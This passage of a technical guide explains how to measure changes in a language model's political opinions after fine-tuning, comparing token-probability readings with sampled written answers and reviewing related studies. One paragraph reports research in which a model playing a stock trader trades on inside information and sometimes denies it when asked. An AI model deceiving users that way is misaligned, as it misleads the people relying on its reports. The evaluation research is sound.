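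Training on neutral datasets, such as film reviews, changed the scores significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, counting each model, pair and scale separately. Training on political datasets did so in 24. If the test measured only political opinion, the neutral datasets should have had little effect. The wording of the instructions also had a strong effect, at least on the economic score. Kamal and colleagues note that earlier work found answers also change when a model doesn't have to pick from the test's options.

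Neutral and political data could still have had different effects. In three of the four Llama 3 pairs, the answers that changed after neutral training moved mostly in the opposite direction to those that changed after political training. Kamal and colleagues chose the political datasets for their subject, not for a shared stance, so there was no reason to expect a shift in a particular direction. The sampling settings barely affected the scores, so the eight results for each instruction were nearly repeats, which can make small changes look statistically significant.

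The result is still a serious problem for anyone who gives the test once before fine-tuning and once after. The score could move because the model's opinions have changed or because it now handles agree-or-disagree questions differently, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Comparing copies trained on opposite answers to the same questions, as Graham and colleagues did, gives much better evidence, because learning the format should affect both copies alike. The accounting company has only one copy, trained on one set of answers. If the model's Political Compass score moved, the company couldn't tell whether the content of the pricing advice caused the change or whether almost any fine-tuning would have done the same.

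## Reading a stance from token probabilities

A tester can read a model's stance from its output distribution without generating any text. The usual methods are to compare the probabilities of the option letters, to calculate an expected rating on a numerical scale, or to score complete replies written in advance. All of them can detect a change too small to alter the model's answer, but they can also return a precise-looking score when the model would write something other than the answers being scored.

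### Option letters

The prompt gives a question, lists the options as A, B and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The software runs the model once and records the probability of each letter as the next token. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 US census questions to 43 models in this way. If $p_i$ is the probability of the letter for option $i$, and there are $k$ options, the score is

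$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j}$$

Dividing each option's probability by the sum of the options' probabilities is called renormalisation. It discards every other token and makes the options' probabilities add up to one. The options can be words as well as letters. For example, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares the probabilities of "for" and "against" on parliamentary motions.

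Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front, so the tester should add their probabilities. This can change which option is most probable. In an example from *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.25 each, and another has a single token with 0.40. The first option is more probable, with a total of 0.50, but greedy decoding would choose the second.

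### What renormalising hides

Suppose the accounting company asks its question about prison sentences, where answer A supports having fewer people in prison and answer B opposes it. The table shows a hypothetical starting model and two ways the fine-tuned model might respond.

| | $p$(A) | $p$(B) | All other tokens | Renormalised score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 80% |
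| Fine-tuned, answers with a letter | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Fine-tuned, starts a paragraph | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 67% |

In the last row, the score is 67% for A, a fall of 13 points, but the two options together have only 3% of the probability. The model has probably learned from the accounting answers to reply in prose, so its next token is likely to be something like "Courts" or "The". The paragraph it then writes could support either side.

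*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports an extreme case of this. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of a hundred readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Three Qwen3 models nearly always started by answering the quoted question instead. The five permitted answers together typically received less than a millionth of the probability, but renormalising over them still produced a forecast. Those forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right.

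Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median probability on the five numbers to above 0.99. The forecasts then predicted the reader's success slightly better than chance. An opinion test could start the reply with "My answer is option", but this pushes a model that would have refused or hedged into choosing a side. The original and fine-tuned models need the same opening words, and the result shows which side each chooses under that pressure.

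A low total doesn't always make the score useless. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, the words "True" and "False" held almost no probability, yet comparing them still predicted fairly well whether the model's own answer to a trivia question was correct. The total is a warning that the score needs checking, for which the tester should report:

- the total probability on the options, or option mass, for each model, along with the unnormalised probabilities;
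- the most probable token overall, and a few greedy answers showing how the model would continue;
- the number of questions on which the option mass is too low to trust, and the rule for deciding that.

There is no agreed cut-off for option mass. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) excludes ratings with an option mass below 0.20, a rule fixed before the experiment, while Guo and colleagues treat a median below 0.5 as a failure. If the mass is too low in only one of the two models, the tester should drop the question from both so that their averages cover the same questions.

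### Expected ratings

Instead of choosing between A and B, the model can rate its agreement with a statement from 0 to 9. The expected rating is the average of the digits, weighted by their renormalised probabilities:

$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,\tilde p_k$$

A model that assigns probability 0.6 to a rating of 7 and 0.4 to a rating of 4 has an expected rating of 5.8. If fine-tuning moves 0.05 of that probability from 7 to 4, the expected rating falls to 5.65, although 7 is still the most probable digit.

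Single-digit ratings make the calculation simple. On a longer scale, the probability of "1" as the next token includes the cases where the model goes on to write "12", so the tester must also calculate how likely the model is to stop after the "1". The length of the scale can also affect the results. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models rated the political leaning of sentences from news outlets, and their agreement with the labels (where 1 is perfect agreement) fell from 0.58 on a 3-point scale to 0.48 on a 21-point scale.

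An expected rating also doesn't show the shape of the distribution. A model that puts all its probability on 5 has the same expected rating as a model that splits it evenly between 1 and 9. The standard deviation distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the first model and 4 for the second. Because there are only ten digits, there is little reason not to publish the whole distribution.

The same calculation works for questionnaires with a scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026, *Navigating the digital spectrum*) needed the Political Compass's private formula to score it from probabilities. They submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and worked out the weight of each answer from the resulting scores. Their reconstructed formula predicted the scores of further random answers almost perfectly, so they could use it to calculate a model's expected position from its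 option probabilities.

Asking for a rating may affect the result. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight models rate states such as how happy or interested they were, and compared the ratings with signs of the same states in the models' activations. The ratings were only weakly related to the activations before the question, and considerably more strongly related to those after it. Opinions may differ from moods in this respect, but it is safest to treat a rating as a response to that particular question.

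### Complete replies

A tester can also write a reply for each side and calculate how probable each one is as the model's answer. For a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the total and the length-adjusted log-likelihoods are

$$\ell(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \bar\ell(y) = \frac{\ell(y)}{n}$$

The second measure is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to a reply the tester wrote to express a stance. This equals the negative log of the reply's perplexity. Wu and colleagues used this measure to find which of six beliefs a model favoured.

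The two formulas can rank two replies differently. Suppose one reply has 5 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and the opposing reply has 12 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. Their total log probabilities are −3.47 and −4.28, so the short reply scores higher. The averages per token are −0.69 and −0.36, so the long reply scores higher by that formula.

Every extra token lowers the total, so the unadjusted formula favours short replies. Dividing by length can overcorrect, because the later parts of a long word or stock phrase are easy to predict from the beginning. For example, *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found that, after early training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher average than one-token plural forms, whichever was grammatical. The simplest precaution is to write opposing replies with the same number of tokens and report the results of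 both formulas.

Some replies are also likely whatever the question. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe a correction that subtracts the reply's log-likelihood without the question:

$$\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y)$$

Wu and colleagues made a similar correction by subtracting the score each reply received after a neutral opening. The shift in Llama-3.1-8B then fell from about 22 percentage points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Training had mostly made replies expressing that belief more probable in any situation. This could still count as a change in the model's beliefs, since a person who feels incapable may say so whatever the topic, but it is weaker evidence that the model applies the belief to the situation it is given.

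Renormalising over complete replies has the problem described above, and the result also depends on which replies the tester includes. *JET* (2026) gives the example of two candidates with likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02, which become 75% and 25%. If the tester adds a paraphrase of the first reply that also has a likelihood of 0.06, the original drops to 43%, even though the two replies expressing that stance now total 86%. The model may also assign a higher likelihood to a wording that the tester didn't think of.

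These choices can determine the outcome of a comparison. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models with two setups that differed in question format, length adjustment and how they combined the scores. The two setups produced largely opposite rankings.

### Precision, cost and sensitivity

Sampled answers vary by chance, but a tester can read the probability of each option directly from the model's output distribution. If the probability of A has fallen from 0.80 to 0.75, the tester would need about 1,100 sampled answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Reading the probability takes one run of each model. The tester still needs many questions, because an exact probability for one question is weak evidence about the rest of the topic.

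Greedy answers would miss this change and can also seem more stable than they are. Debevc and colleagues found that when a model had to commit to its top choice, its uncertainty showed up as greater sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. This was especially clear in the Qwen models.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested token probabilities as a cheap way to detect when a company has quietly changed a model. They sent the letter "x" to the original and altered versions of five models, ten times each, and compared the average log-probabilities of the first token in the replies. The method was sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning, although changes made with low-rank adapters were harder to find. At GPT-4.1's prices, testing a model every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for a method that compares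 generated text.

This sensitivity is also a problem for measuring opinions. The probabilities of replies to the prompt "x" change after almost any training, even though the letter has nothing to do with politics. A small change in the probability of A is therefore weak evidence of a stance shift unless the neutral control changes less. Probabilities from commercial services fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the servers process other customers' requests in the same batch, so the tester should repeat each reading and average the results.

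### Position and letter preferences

A model may favour a letter whatever the option says. To measure this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with its options in different orders and calculated

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders. With two options, an A-bias of 0.2 means that A gets 70% on average, even though each answer appears there half the time. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

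Once the researchers averaged over the orders of the answer options, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers remained closer to an even split than to the census results. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census results than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

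This is a serious problem for reading opinions from a single order of options. It is weaker evidence that models have no opinions, because the survey includes questions about things like sex and health insurance, which a model doesn't have, so an even split is a reasonable answer. The models are also old. Debevc and colleagues tested newer ones on the Political Compass and measured how often a model's most probable answer pointed in the libertarian-left direction, with 50% expected by chance. Gemma 3 1B scored 50%, but the 27B version scored about 70%, so the larger model was responding to the content of the propositions.

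Their work also shows that a model that always picked the first option, "Strongly disagree", would score +4.36 on the social scale, well into the authoritarian half. Debevc and colleagues removed this error by averaging over four versions of each question, reversing the order of the answers, the order of the letters, both or neither. A model that guesses at random, or follows only the position or letter of an option, then scores at the centre, though one that always agrees can still score away from it. The drawback is that if a model moves to the centre after fine-tuning, it may have become more moderate or may have stopped responding to the propositions.

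Subtracting the score before training doesn't remove the problem, since fine-tuning more than doubled the effect of option order in one of Graham and colleagues' copies. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give a way to see what has changed. They put each option in every position once and calculate two figures. The flip rate $F$ is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers to those questions. The usual measure of letter bias, the same standard deviation over all questions, is exactly their product:

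$$\text{letter bias} = F \times \sigma$$

On two-option questions, two models can have the same letter bias (how far the share of A answers is from one half) but different flip rates (how often the choice changes when the options are reversed). If a model flips on half the questions and picks A in 60% of those answers, its letter bias is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. A model that flips on only a tenth of the questions, but always picks A there, has a bias of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The first model's opinions are much less reliable. Ok and colleagues found that dividing out a model's general preference for each letter reduces the bias but hardly changes the flip rate. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, though partly by making answers consistently wrong. Testers can't detect this on opinion questions, which have no wrong answers, so they should report the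 flip rate before any correction for both the original and the fine-tuned model.

Models can also give an option more probability because it is familiar. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) used factual questions that five models had answered correctly without being given options. When the researchers listed the right answer beside three more famous wrong ones, the models chose it only 52% of the time. A model asked to choose between political parties or politicians could likewise favor the more famous one.

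### Interfaces that show only a few tokens

Anyone with a model's weights can read the probability of every possible next token, but outside auditors usually depend on what a commercial interface returns. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens.

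If B isn't among the tokens shown, its probability can't exceed that of the least probable token shown, or the total probability left over from those tokens. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave missing options the smaller of these two values. This is harmless when A has 0.90 and the limit for B is 0.01, but it matters more when the model is about to write a paragraph and neither letter appears. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gives every option the same probability in that case, which would make a model that had started refusing look perfectly balanced. A tester measuring a stance shift should record the answer as missing.

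Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, did not use token probabilities, citing poor calibration and limited access. Instead, they had each model write a percentage for every option. This works with any chatbot, but the written percentages may not match the probabilities with which the model gives each answer.

### Ratings after training on sports teams

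In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (January 2026), Owen Terry used expected-style ratings from a restricted interface to test whether training a model on sports preferences changed its political opinions. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with low-rank adapters. Every training example asked for the model's favourite sports team and gave only a team's name as the answer. Terry trained one copy on 98 examples naming teams from coastal US states and the other on 99 naming teams from the South, expecting the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative.

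The test had nine questions, fixed in advance, which the models answered with a digit from 0 to 9. Eight covered support for gay marriage, abortion, immigration, the right to bear arms, social welfare, the immigration agency ICE and each of the two main parties. The ninth covered how serious a problem climate change is. For each answer, Terry took the five most probable tokens, the maximum the interface would return, and renormalised their probabilities.

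The starting model put more than 95% of the probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned copies spread the probability much more widely, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. The starting model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while the copies occasionally answered 1. The starting model rated its support for ICE at 5, while the copies often answered 0. But the two copies resembled each other on most questions and showed no overall move to the left or right, since both supported gun rights more than the starting model did and both supported abortion.

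Terry then took some of the most surprising ratings, presented each one to the model as its own answer and asked it 50 times to explain the rating. The starting model sorted the explanations into categories. Some defended the rating, such as "The choice of 1 was to show that I do not support gay marriage". Others gave 9 as the correct answer, or called marriage equality a basic human right without addressing the contradiction. Many were incoherent, especially those from the coastal copy, which explained a 9 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

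The copies' opinions may really have changed. The shifts on abortion, guns and ICE might look libertarian, except that the southern copy also sometimes gave social welfare a 9. With nine questions, each in a single wording, it is easy to find a pattern that wouldn't hold with more questions or other wordings.

Terry suggests that the copies may instead have just learned to state opinions. The starting model tended to preface its explanations by saying it had no personal opinions, and every training example stated a preference without hedging. This suggestion fits the move from 5 to 0 on ICE, where the 5 may have been a way of avoiding the question, but it doesn't explain why a model that already gave gay marriage a 9 would sometimes give it a 1.

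The third explanation is noise, which can produce an apparent shift by itself. Suppose fine-tuning spreads a fifth of the probability evenly over the ten digits. If the model was certain to answer 9, its expected rating drops to 8.1, because a rating at the top of the scale can only fall. If it was certain to answer 5, its expected rating barely changes, to 4.9. Support for gay marriage would then seem to drop by almost a point without any change of opinion. Noise doesn't explain frequent zeros on ICE, though, unless it favours some digits over others.

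The incoherent explanations support the noise account less than they seem to, because the copies also gave incoherent and contradictory explanations for ratings that matched the starting model's. Training on replies of two or three words may have made the copies worse at writing longer ones while leaving their ratings meaningful. The five-token limit also adds doubt, because it can leave out half the digits when a distribution is wide.

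Comparing the two copies shows that the teams' region made little difference, but not whether the changes came from expressing preferences, from sport or from training on very short answers. A control trained on equally short factual answers, such as the capitals of countries, would have helped separate these causes.

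## When token probabilities and the model's answers disagree

The accounting company's customers see only the finished reply, which may support a different side from the option with the highest probability. Fine-tuning can also change the probabilities a great deal while barely changing the replies, or the reverse. The company could then reach opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning changed the model's opinions, depending on which of the two it measures.

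### How a written answer comes about

When a reply is a single letter sampled at a temperature of 1, the token probabilities should match how often the model gives each answer. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) states that token probabilities may be a good approximation of these frequencies, but only for answers that fit in one token.

Most models write something before they commit to an answer. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the text that comes before the answer and $a$ is the answer, then

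$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The probability that the model gives a particular answer is a sum over every text it might write before that answer, including no text. A tester who reads the probabilities of the option letters at the first position learns only what the model would answer if it began with one of those letters, which it may almost never do.

The text before the answer is often just an opening phrase, such as "Sure" or "I believe the answer is". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) also warns that a first token can be a valid letter without being an answer, like the "A" in "A fair system would...". Some newer models nearly always start the same way. According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability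 on one first token when it answers school mathematics problems. It solved about as many problems when the researchers made it start with a less likely token, so a tester could learn almost nothing about its answers from the first token.

A refusal contains no option at all, but a first-token score that counts only the listed options will still favour one of them.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can decide the answer. Suppose the starting model begins 60% of its replies about prison by discussing rehabilitation, and 90% of those replies support shorter sentences. The other 40% begin with what theft costs shops, and 20% of those support shorter sentences. Overall support is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. After fine-tuning on business advice, the model begins with rehabilitation in only 30% of replies, and support falls by 21 points to $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times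 0.2 = 0.41$, although each opening leads to support as often as before. A tester who gave both models the same reasoning text and read the probabilities after it would find no change.

For a model that reasons before answering, the tester can instead sample $K$ reasoning texts from each model, read the option probability after each one, and average:

$$\hat P(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(a \mid x, r_k)$$

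With the starting model's figures, this estimate has half the variance of counting $K$ sampled answers. The advantage disappears if the reasoning already determines the answer.

The decoding rule, which is how the software picks each token, can also cause disagreement. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable answer. If a model opens with one argument for A 40% of the time, and with each of two arguments for B 30% of the time, its greedy answer is A, but 60% of its sampled answers are B. The same problem can affect ratings that take more than one token. A model might give 70 a probability of 0.3 and each rating from 80 to 89 a probability of 0.05. The most probable rating is 70, but if each digit is a separate token, greedy decoding will start with an 8 because the ratings in the 80s have a total probability of 0.5.

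### Two questions about criminal justice

Suppose the company asks the model two yes-or-no questions, one about ending mandatory minimum sentences and one about abolishing cash bail, and the model answers each in one word. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Minimum sentences | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.05 → 0.45 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Greedy answer | No → No | No → Yes |
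| "Yes" among sampled answers, temperature 1 | 5% → 45% | 49% → 51% |
| "Yes" among sampled answers, temperature 0.1 | 0% → 12% | 40% → 60% |

A tester who recorded only greedy answers would report no change on minimum sentences, although the share of sampled answers in favour has risen by 40 points. The same tester would report a complete reversal on bail, where that share has moved by only 2 points. Sampling about 15 answers from each model would usually be enough to detect the first change, but detecting the second would take about 9,800 from each.

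The last row follows from the softmax formula. With two options, a temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, which exaggerates differences near an even split and shrinks them elsewhere. At this temperature, the bail question appears to have moved more than the sentencing question. Testers often choose a low temperature to make results repeatable, as Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues did in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) when they tested models on general knowledge. In opinion tests, a low temperature brings back much of the distortion of greedy answers.

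The greedy answer still shows what customers will see if the company runs its assistant at a temperature of 0. Everyone who asks about bail will get the new answer, and the answers on minimum sentences will not change.

### Llama-2 and the example answer "C"

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often chat models' first-token probabilities and written answers disagree on opinion questions. They tested six models that are now old, three from the Llama-2 family and three from Mistral, on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest probability of being the first token in the reply. To identify the written answer, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies, and it found the chosen option with 99% accuracy.

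Token probabilities and the model's answers disagreed 66.2% of the time in the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and 13.3% in the largest, with 70 billion. Refusals explain much of this gap, because the smallest model refused about half the questions and the largest fewer than a tenth. But a considerable share of the mismatches were unrelated to refusals.

Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in all but one of them. Showing them an example of the format worked less well than that instruction in five of the six. The example was a dummy question that ended with "Answer: C", and the largest Llama-2 model then gave "C" the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% with the plain instruction. Its written answers to the prompt with the example were spread much more evenly over the options. When Wang and colleagues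 changed the example answer to "A/B/C", both the first-token probabilities and the written answers shifted towards A and B.

This can also mislead a before-and-after test. If fine-tuning makes a model copy examples more closely, its first-token probabilities will shift towards the example's letter, and the tester may mistake this for a change of opinion.

In five of the six models, the written answers also varied less when the options changed order. The smallest Llama-2 model may seem more consistent than it is, because its refusals stay the same whatever the order.

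### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated this test directly on current models, but several narrower comparisons suggest that the gap has closed for some of them and not for others.

*MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark that asks for the morals of fables, measures accuracy both from the first token a model writes and from the probabilities of the answer options. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% by first token and 71.0% by option probabilities, and GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found a much larger gap for Llama-2 7B, which scored 41.0% on a knowledge test when they marked its text and 34.9% when they marked its first-token probabilities. But the *MORABLES* comparison uses only the first token of the text, so it would not detect an answer that begins with one option's letter and then supports another option.

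*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares models' token probabilities with their written ratings of generic statements, item by item. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating on 95% to 99% of items, depending on the question. A model from the OLMo family did so on as few as 58%. Every model put nearly all its probability on valid answers, so opening phrases and refusals can't explain OLMo's lower figure. Its written ratings still correlated with the expected ratings, at between 0.77 and 0.91.

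*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test, covering eight ways of getting a survey answer out of a model. It used them to simulate 32 million answers to four political surveys from the US and Germany, with models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. It also presented the answer options as letters or full text and in reversed order, then measured how well a model's answers agreed across these versions. The figures below are for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, and 1 means perfect agreement.

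| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First token, after the words "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First token, limited to the listed options | 0.53 |
| Written choice in a fixed format | 0.74 |
| Open reply, which the same model then classifies | 0.76 |

The fixed format also limits the model to the listed options, so that restriction alone doesn't explain its better result. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that such formats resemble the tasks used in instruction tuning. Starting the reply with "My answer is" helped very little in their study, a reason to be cautious about that remedy. However, the study asked models to predict how particular people would answer, and a method that suits this task may not be the best one for measuring a model's own stance.

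Methods based on token probabilities also gave more invalid answers, particularly with reasoning models, even though Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities after the reasoning had finished. Reasoning models also cause problems in written surveys. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), four of the five reasoning models gave too few responses in at least two of the four studies.

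The gap between token probabilities and answers has therefore narrowed for models that answer immediately in the requested format. First-token probabilities are no longer a sensible way to measure the opinions of models that reason before answering, and token probabilities were not available for any of the reasoning models in *MORABLES*.

### Disagreement over pronouns

When a model's token probabilities and its answers disagree on a matter of opinion, it is hard to tell what has gone wrong because opinions have no right answer. Pronouns are easier to check. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) told six models which pronouns a person uses, then tested in two ways whether the models used them correctly. In the probability test, they put each pronoun into a prepared sentence and took the one that gave the lowest perplexity. In the generation test, they had the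 model continue the text five times and checked the first pronoun in each continuation.

Let $m$ be 1 if the probability test gives the correct pronoun and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar g$ be the share of continuations that pass the generation test. The disagreement on that item is

$$d = m(1-\bar g) + (1-m)\,\bar g$$

If the model is correct on the probability test and in four of the five continuations, $d$ is 0.2. Across three datasets, the two methods disagreed on 20.2% of instances, and on 24.2% of those with the less common pronoun "xe".

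Agreement on the other 80% is less reassuring than it seems, because two methods that both give mostly correct results will often agree by chance. On one dataset of prepared sentences, most results were correct by either method, but the correlation between them was close to zero, so a model's failure on the probability test hardly helped predict whether it would fail on the same item in its own writing. On another dataset, Subramonian and colleagues built the test sentences from text that the models had generated, and the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.76. Sharing some text makes the two tests more likely to agree, but the result still suggests that anyone who scores prepared replies to an opinion question should write them in the model's style.

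Some disagreement is unavoidable with sampling. If the valid options have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ at the point where the model chooses, a sampled choice will differ from the most probable one with probability

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{\max_i p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

That figure is 45% for the fine-tuned model on the question about minimum sentences, although neither measurement is faulty. Comparing the probability of "yes" with how often the model answers "yes" over many samples avoids the problem.

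Subramonian and colleagues also read 2,400 continuations themselves. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name, and the automatic generation test counted this as correct. The test also missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text. Generated text is therefore more trustworthy than token probabilities only if it is scored carefully.

### When the model doesn't have to choose

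Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how much a model's answers depend on whether it is forced to choose one. They gave ten models, all now old, the 62 propositions of the Political Compass and listed the four options without telling the models to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. Even the model that answered most often, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions.

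The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. Of these, 95 included a disclaimer that the model couldn't express an opinion, but only 6 were outright refusals. Another 63 gave arguments for both sides, and 22 gave arguments for one side. Those 22 came close to taking a position, but the questionnaire would have recorded them as no answer.

They then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 versions still gave few valid answers or none. The Llama-2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view", and it contradicted itself this way on 23 of the 62 propositions.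 Its answers changed again when it could reply freely.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model normally declines to take sides, the side it picks when forced to choose is poor evidence of its values. This is a strong objection to calling a model left-wing or right-wing based on a forced-choice test. It is a weaker objection to comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because a different choice under the same instruction means that training changed something. However, the change may be in how the model reacts to the instruction to choose, which customers won't include when they ask an ordinary question.

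### Text or probabilities

The main argument for testing written answers is that users read them. A customer asks about prison in their own words and reads the reply, and Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that imitate such use. Subramonian and colleagues extend this principle to other products, so a program that ranks existing texts by probability should be tested on the probabilities it assigns.

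Those who prefer probabilities object that prompting and sampling also add noise. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Hu and Levy, who advised against replacing probability measurements with prompts when a task can easily be expressed as a direct comparison of probabilities. For example, a tester can compare the probabilities a model assigns to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence without asking which is better. Opinion surveys fit this approach less naturally. Measuring the probabilities of the answer letters after a multiple-choice question still requires a prompt, so it has the weaknesses of both methods. Hu and Levy's advice better supports comparing the probabilities of complete statements.

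Sorokovikova and colleagues found token probabilities steadier than written answers when they gave Llama 3.1 8B knowledge questions and assigned it different personas, such as a refugee or a man. The model's accuracy had an average standard deviation of 0.013 when they scored the options by log-likelihood and 0.020 when it wrote its answers. Wang and colleagues found written answers steadier when they reordered the options of opinion questions, so neither method is steadier in general. Steadiness alone also doesn't make a test good, since a test that always returned "C" would be perfectly steady.

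In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a model playing a stock trader has traded on inside information and must report whether it did. Even if the model assigns a much higher probability to admitting the trade, random sampling will occasionally produce a denial. Shkolnikov calls treating that denial as the model's preference "selection misattribution", and proposes checking which report has the higher score before the software picks a token.

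The warning applies to anyone who quotes one alarming reply as proof of a model's politics. It applies less to a tester who samples fifty replies, because the frequencies show which answer is usual and which is rare. When a model reasons before answering, the order of the scores at one token doesn't establish its opinion either. In the prison example, the model favoured shorter sentences after discussing rehabilitation and opposed them after discussing shops. Shkolnikov also accepts that a model that lies to one customer in ten does practical harm by misleading those customers, whichever answer scored highest.

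### Both readings of the economics models

The economics experiment by Graham and colleagues used sampled letters in one test and token probabilities in another. In the forced-choice test, each copy of GPT-4.1 answered with a single letter, five times for each order of the options, at a temperature of 1. At most 0.1% of replies were unusable. The large forced-choice shifts described earlier, 28 points to the right and 16 to the left, were calculated from these letters. On OpinionQA, where the researchers read first-token probabilities, the same two copies moved by 0.04 or less.

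It would be easy to conclude that the answers moved a lot and the probabilities hardly at all, but the scales aren't comparable. The OpinionQA score is a difference between two average distances, from the model's answers $M$ to those of Republicans $R$ and Democrats $D$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|W(M,R) - W(M,D)| \le W(D,R)$$

where $W$ is the distance between two sets of answers. The score can therefore never exceed the distance between the parties themselves. If they were 0.10 apart on average, the right-trained copy's fall from +0.05 to +0.01 would cover a fifth of the possible range.

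The shift measured from token probabilities was much larger on the Political Compass, where the right-trained copy moved by more than four points on a 20-point scale. Graham and colleagues counted only the most probable answer to each proposition on that test, so when two answers were about equally probable, a slight change in probability could flip which one was counted, as on the bail question.

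Their experiment with Gemma-3 12B is a better example of a real disagreement. It compares a judge model's scores for written answers, from 0 to 1, with the share of forced choices that were left-coded. Negative numbers mean a shift to the right.

| Training data for Gemma-3 12B | Written answers | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.09 | +0.07 |
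| Snobbish love of classical music | +0.01 | −0.12 |
| False food-safety answers | +0.01 | −0.12 |

The copies trained on classical music or false food-safety answers showed no detectable shift in their open replies, but they chose right-coded options considerably more often. Both tests used generated answers, so the difference comes from forcing a choice, not from reading probabilities. Part of it may be a preference for the first option. Graham and colleagues don't report reversing the options for Gemma, and in GPT-4.1, presenting them in only one order had exaggerated most of the rightward shifts. The copies may also have acquired a mild leaning that appears only when they can't hedge.

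### Choosing a reading

The company should decide what it wants to know before choosing a test:

| Question | Reading |
|---|---|
| What will customers be told? | Repeated sampled replies, with the product's own instructions, temperature and reasoning |
| What will software that takes one fixed answer receive? | The greedy answer |
| Which side does the model take when it can't hedge? | Sampled forced choices, in both orders |
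| Has training moved the model's leaning, even slightly? | Option probabilities, averaged over sampled reasoning if the model reasons first |

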